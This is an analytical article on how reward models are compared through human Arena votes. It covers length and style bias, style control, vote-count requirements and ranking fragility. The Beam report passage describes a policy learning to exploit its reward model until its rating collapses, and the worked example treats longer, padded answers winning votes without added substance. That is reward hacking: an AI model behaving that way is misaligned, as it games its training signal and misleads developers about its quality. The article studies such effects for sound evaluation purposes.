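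A low score on Arena-StyleConflict does not by itself make a reward model bad. In PPE, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of votes, which beats three of the nine reward models. The same rule would score zero on Arena-StyleConflict, where always picking the shorter answer would score 100%. A reward model that uses length as a clue when it is otherwise unsure will do badly on a test containing only cases where voters preferred the shorter answer, even if the clue helps it overall.

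The gains after correction could likewise mean either that a reward model judges substance better or that it has become biased towards short answers. To make the second explanation less likely, Liu and colleagues allowed each correction to reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by no more than a fixed amount. A fuller test would add a matching set of battles in which the longer, more formatted answer won.

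PPE has a similar set of votes in which the shorter answer won, and its nine reward models were each right on between 46% and 63% of them. InternLM2-7B, which is in both studies, scored lowest of the nine in PPE but highest of the five on Arena-StyleConflict, so the low average on Arena-StyleConflict partly reflects which reward models Liu and colleagues tested. Nemotron-340B did best in PPE on votes for the shorter answer, but the policy trained with it came last in Arena. With nine policies this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a reward model less biased toward length will produce a policy that wins more votes.

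Liu and colleagues also trained policies with the original and corrected versions of the Mistral-7B reward model. With the original, a small Qwen model's average answer grew from 274 words to 331. With the corrected version, it grew only to 285, and an AI judge rated the answers slightly higher in quality (4.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3). The corrected version also made a small Llama model's answers shorter, with no difference in quality. These policies were not put to a human vote. If voters favored length as they usually do, Arena's raw ranking could place the policy trained with the corrected reward model lower even if its answers were just as good.

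### Later experiments with people

Few studies since 2024 have combined controlled training with human votes. *RSI Arena* has votes on ten policies with a common starting point, but its agents differed in their data, methods and amount of training, so it can't isolate the effect of a reward model. An AI judge's ratings on WildBench had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the policies' scores from votes before style control. Results on two sets of competition math problems had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30, although with ten policies, correlations below about 0.65 could be due to chance.

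The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks policies' ratings in an in-house arena during training, while the reward model keeps scoring new answers. The reward model compares two answers at a time. Under the first training recipe, the policy's rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. Under a second recipe, the rating leveled off early, and under the final one it rose throughout. The developers also subtracted a penalty for long answers because the reward model favored them.

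Because of the collapse, a single Arena score would have made the reward model look good if it was taken early in the policy's training and bad if it was taken later. A fair comparison between reward models therefore has to fix the amount of training in advance or measure each policy at several points.

The Beam developers also checked their arena against people. It predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with another model, GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. This close match covers only one pair of models.

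*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines almost the same question as Frick and colleagues, but for creative writing: whether the judge that is more accurate on fixed examples also trains the better policy. It rates the policies with a reference evaluator instead of Arena's voters. It also distinguishes a judge's accuracy on stories by people from its accuracy on a policy's changing output. Checking the second against human judgments would require new votes on pairs of answers from several stages of training, which the 2024 experiment did not collect.

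## A worked example: three reward models ranked by Arena score

In this hypothetical example, a developer trains three policies from one base model, each against a different reward model, and enters them in Arena to find out which reward model is best. The only number from real votes is the length coefficient of 0.249, which LMSYS estimated in 2024.

This example uses three reward models, A, B and C, and each policy has the letter of the reward model it was trained against. A policy's substance is the lead it would have over the base model if both wrote equally long answers. Training against A improves substance most and leaves answer length unchanged. Training against C improves substance least but makes answers much longer. B falls between them on both.

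| Policy | Substance (log-odds) | Extra length (standard deviations) | Effect of length (log-odds) | Raw gain (points) | Adjusted gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 42 | 21 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.299 | 61 | 9 |

For C, the extra length contributes 1.2 × 0.249, or 0.299, and substance contributes 0.05. The total of 0.349 is about 61 points at 174 points per unit. Style control removes the 0.299, leaving 0.05, or about 9 points.

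The adjustment reverses the order. C leads A by 26 points in the raw ranking, and so should win about 53.7% of decisive votes against it, but trails A by 26 points in the adjusted ranking. The developer's choice between them would therefore depend on which ranking they used.

The differences in length are large but possible. If the relative difference in length has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the base model writes 300 tokens, B writes about 405 and C about 640. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, style control lowered no policy's score by more than seven points, so the effect in a real comparison may be much smaller. In *RSI Arena*, though, style control moved some policies' scores by more than the 52 points that C loses here.

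### How much of the extra length is useful

The raw score counts the whole effect of length as merit, and the adjusted score counts none of it. The right score for C could be anywhere between the two, because some of its extra text may be steps or examples that readers needed, and some may be padding.

Let u be the share of the length coefficient that reflects real usefulness. A policy's merit is then its substance plus u × 0.249 × its extra length.

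| Useful share u | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 21 | 9 | A, B, C |
| 25% | 35 | 26 | 22 | A, B, C |
| 50% | 35 | 32 | 35 | A and C level, then B |
| 75% | 35 | 37 | 48 | C, B, A |
| 100% | 35 | 42 | 61 | C, B, A |

C passes B when u reaches 40% and passes A at about 50%. B passes A at 64%. At 50%, all three are within about three points of each other, so the developer would have little reason to prefer one reward model over the others.

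Every row of the table is consistent with the same votes, so collecting more votes would not show which row is right. *What Wins a Vote?* had the same problem with bold text on the French arena.

A single share is also a simplification. If the first half standard deviation of extra length is all useful and the rest is padding, the three policies have merits of 35, 42 and 30 points. B then ranks first, which it does not do at any value of u in the table.

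### When training causes the length

In its post on style control, LMSYS calls length a possible confounder and adds that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. A confounder is an outside factor that distorts a comparison. For example, if Arena had happened to give policy C easier prompts, prompt difficulty would be a confounder, and the developer would want to remove its effect.

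In this example, length is instead a mediator, which is what *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) calls a variable that carries part of a cause's effect on an outcome. The three policies started from the same model, and training with reward model C made policy C's answers longer, which in turn affected the votes.

Controlling for a mediator removes that part of the effect. According to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), what remains is the "controlled direct effect", which is often worth knowing but differs from the full effect. The raw and adjusted rankings therefore answer two questions:

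- Which reward model produces the policy that Arena's voters like most, if the developer uses it as it is?
- Which one would produce the policy they like most if all three policies wrote equally long answers?

Models from different companies on the public leaderboard differ in many ways, but these three policies differ only in their reward models and in chance variation between training runs. If Arena also treats them equally, the gap between their raw scores estimates the full effect of the reward model on votes without any assumption about length. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often spoil a sound experiment by controlling for a variable that the treatment changed.

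The adjusted ranking may still be more useful to a developer who plans to limit answer length in the final product and wants to know which reward model would then do best. But the regression only estimates how C would do at the base model's length, since nobody has seen such a policy. The estimate can be wrong if something else, such as how well C knows a topic, affects both length and votes.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) lets us compare this kind of estimate with a more direct test. In the study, GPT-4 wrote concise answers, detailed answers and answers aimed at higher quality. Each set was judged against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers, and then against reference answers of similar length. The table shows how often each set won.

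| GPT-4's answers | People, usual reference | AI judge, usual reference | AI judge, adjusted by regression | AI judge, similar length | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

In all three rows, the regression shifted the AI judge's result more than matching the lengths did. It removed the higher-quality answers' entire advantage, although both the judge and the people still preferred them at similar length. The new reference answers may have differed in more than length, and AlpacaEval's regression is not the same as Arena's. Still, the results suggest that adjusting scores can overcorrect.

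Adjustment clearly helps against simpler tricks. Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the adjustment, it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. But the adjustment also made a new trick possible. Cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters gave it a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the first version of the regression raised to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of length. A safeguard in the final version reduced the figure to 12.2%.

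The developer could avoid the hypothetical question by changing the reward model, retraining C and asking people to vote on the result. With the correction by Liu and colleagues, this would take fairly few resources. On Arena-StyleConflict, the correction raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 for a method that retrains the reward model.

### A benchmark that shares the voters' taste

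Before training any policies, the developer might have compared the reward models on a benchmark built from Arena votes. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 pairs of answers, and voters preferred the longer answer in 600 of them, close to the 59.8% in the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The accuracies below are again invented.

| Reward model | Longer answer won (600 pairs) | Shorter answer won (400 pairs) | All 1,000 pairs | Both groups weighted equally |
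|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 62% | 62.0% | 62% |
| B | 70% | 52% | 62.8% | 61% |
| C | 80% | 38% | 63.2% | 59% |

C has the highest overall accuracy because its preference for long answers is right more often than it is wrong. The benchmark therefore ranks the reward models C, B, A, the same order in which the raw Arena scores rank their policies. Both rankings depend on the same preference for long answers, but the developer could easily mistake them for two independent confirmations that C is best.

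Weighting the two groups equally ranks the models A, B, C. This weighting is no more neutral than style control, because it assumes that longer answers are no better on average.

Some evidence supports both links in this chain. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models were all strongly biased towards features such as lists, bold text, links and emoji. They also found that biasing less than 1% of a reward model's training data could bias the model significantly, so two reward models trained on nearly the same data could differ in their biases. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that a reward model's bias towards length carries over to the policy trained with it. The better a reward model was at choosing a good concise answer over a bad long one, the less its policy depended on length to win on AlpacaEval.

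The problem can be less severe than in the table. For the nine real policies, adjusting for style only slightly weakened the correlation between agreement with votes and Arena scores. A developer can check for the problem by testing the reward models on answers that a program can verify. When Frick and colleagues always picked the longer answer on such tests, they chose the correct one only 46% of the time, and 31% on code. A reward model that leads the benchmark because it favors longer answers should lose its lead on these tests.

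### How many votes the comparison needs

Suppose two of the policies are 10 points apart. The better one should win 51.44% of decisive votes in direct battles, which is 1.44 percentage points above an even split. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decisive votes needed to detect such a margin:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the margin, 0.0144. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval, and z₂ depends on how sure the developer wants to be of detecting the gap.

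With z₂ = 0, the result is about 4,600 votes. If the observed gap is exactly 10 points, the interval just excludes zero. But the observed gap is as likely to be below 10 points as above, so the developer has only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance (z₂ = 0.84) requires about 9,500 votes, and a 90% chance requires about 12,700.

Many battles produce no decisive vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among voters, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". At those rates, 4,600 decisive votes take about 7,200 battles and 9,500 take about 14,800. Three policies from one base model would probably need more battles, because Lee found that ties are more common between closely matched models.

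The choice of opponents matters even more. If the two policies are compared only with outside models, each policy's score has its own error, and the developer needs about 19,000 decisive votes per policy, or 38,000 in total, to match the precision of 9,500 direct votes. Comparing all three policies directly is more efficient, because A's results against C and C's against B also help compare A with B. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, about 6,300 decisive votes for each of the three pairs are enough, or 19,000 in total.

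Adjusting for length can raise these numbers. Suppose C's answers are on average 1.2 standard deviations longer than A's, and the difference varies from battle to battle with a standard deviation of s. If the regression were fitted only to these battles, measuring the adjusted gap as precisely as the raw gap would take 1 + (1.2/s)² times as many votes. That is 2.4 times as many if s is 1, and 6.8 times as many if s is 0.5.

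If C's answers were always longer by the same amount, no number of these battles could separate the effect of length from C's quality, and the length coefficient would have to come entirely from battles between other models. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out the same limit for AlpacaEval, which does not check whether a model's answers are ever as short as its rival's.

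Lee's formula gives a best case because it treats every vote as independent. Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt in Arena data, but that test does not cover influences that all the votes share, such as an unusual mix of visitors during the week of the experiment. If such influences typically shifted the win rate by half a percentage point in either direction, Lee's formula for correlated votes would require about 180,000 votes instead of 9,500 for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. Collecting extra votes over several separate weeks would help more than collecting the same number in one week.

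Most comparisons in Lee's Arena data were far easier. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the typical winner took 82% of the votes, a lead that 26 votes would have been enough to detect with 90% power. Only six pairs were closer than 60 to 40. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin, but this would be almost useless for similar policies, because the margin of error with 50 votes is about 14 percentage points, roughly ten times the gap the developer is trying to detect.

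### A lead that two votes can reverse

Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how few votes have to be removed from a data set to change the top-ranked model (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough.

Their method estimates how much the gap between two models would change without each vote. It removes the votes that matter most and fits the Bradley-Terry model again to confirm the change. Surprising results have the most influence, and both removed votes were major upsets. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these two losses it overtook another version of GPT-4. (The paper gives the original order of the two versions differently in different places, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

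The result is less alarming than it sounds, because it mostly shows that the two versions were tied. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they removed a random 1% of the votes, and the leader kept first place in 77 of them. Removing a random 1% should shift the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. For the order to change in 23% of trials, the original gap must have been only about 7% of a standard error. A statistically significant gap would have been almost 30 times as large.

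The same reasoning applies to the three policies. In a direct comparison with n decisive votes, a barely significant lead amounts to about 1.96√n more wins than losses. With 4,600 votes, that is 133 votes, so erasing the lead would require removing about 2.9% of the data, all of it wins for the leader. With 57,477 votes between the same two models, removing 0.8% would erase a barely significant lead. The percentage alone therefore makes large data sets look more fragile than small ones.

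Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the ranks Arena derives from confidence intervals, and removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. These ranks are less fragile, but 29 is still a small number of votes. When a model is close to a sharp cutoff, a few votes can change its rank, which is a good reason to publish the scores and intervals along with the ranks.

On MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this ranking was harder to change because the voters were experts and the questions were carefully chosen. Wider gaps between the models may have mattered as much, since MT-bench included only six models. Huang and colleagues' method also cannot prove that a ranking is stable, because it can miss groups of votes that have a large effect only when removed together.

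Some upsets are probably mistakes. In The Decoder's article *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, study co-author Tamara Broderick says that perhaps voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". Random clicks would not favor any of the three policies, but they would make real differences harder to detect. If 10% of votes were random, the 10-point gap would shrink to 9 points, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 11,700 decisive votes.

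### Voters who disagree

An average can also hide disagreement among voters. Suppose half of Arena's voters don't care about length, and the other half give it twice the weight of the estimated coefficient, 0.249. The first half prefer A to C by 26 points, and the second half prefer C to A by 78. Together they put C ahead by roughly 26 points, as in the raw ranking, even though A would serve half of them better.

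Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for such differences among 115 English-speaking Arena users who had each voted in at least 25 battles. They ranked up to 20 models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one from all users. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

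The data do not support such a strong conclusion. These users wrote 59 different prompts on average, which gives about six battles for each of 20 models, so the standard error of one user's score for a model is around 140 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, users with identical tastes would show an average rank correlation of only about 0.55 with the overall ranking. The Elo ratings gave 0.43, which is not far below that.

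Both figures come from the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 can't reflect differences in taste either. It more likely arises because Bradley-Terry scores are unstable with so few votes. Bradley-Terry gives an extreme score to a chatbot that has won all of its three or four decisive battles, whereas Elo starts all chatbots at the same rating and moves them gradually. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences better.

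There is some evidence that the differences between users are real. A neural network given the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ratings did. But the network was tested on only 18 users, and its settings were chosen by its results on those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement between users is noise.

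The developer's safest response is to check the result among the people who will use the product. If they are programmers who like short answers, for example, the developer could compare A and C using only votes on coding prompts, or recruit programmers as voters. Each group would need about as many votes as the whole experiment to detect a gap of the same size.

### Setting up the test

Before any voting starts, the developer should choose which checkpoint (a version saved during training) of each policy to use. A simple rule is enough, such as taking the last checkpoint after the same number of training steps. If the budget allows several training runs, each reward model should get the same number, and all the results should count.

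All three policies should then be in Arena during the same weeks, with an equal number of battles for each pair. This allows direct comparisons and protects them from changes in the voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* attributes part of the rise in "both are bad" votes to higher standards, after accounting for changes in prompts, models and the website. Voters could therefore hold two policies tested months apart to different standards.

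The developer should publish the raw scores, the adjusted scores and the length coefficient used in the adjustment. Readers also need the average length of each policy's answers, how much it varies, and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. They could then work out that C beats A only if more than half of the effect of length reflects real usefulness. They could also check whether C ever wrote answers as short as A's, because the adjusted score is mostly guesswork if it didn't.

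If the result is inconclusive, the developer should state how large a gap the test could have detected. Lee notes that people often read a failure to find a difference as evidence that two models are equal. With 2,000 direct decisive votes, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 22 points. It would probably detect the 26-point gap between A and C and probably miss the 8-point raw gap between A and B.

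Finally, the developer needs a measure that does not depend on votes, such as accuracy on math problems, programming tasks with automatic tests, or factual questions with known answers. If C improved as much as A over the base model on these tasks, its longer answers would probably contain something useful. If it hardly improved, padding would be the more likely explanation for its votes. Explanations and advice have no answer key, so the developer could ask people to use the policies' responses to complete a task or answer questions about the content, and compare how well they do.
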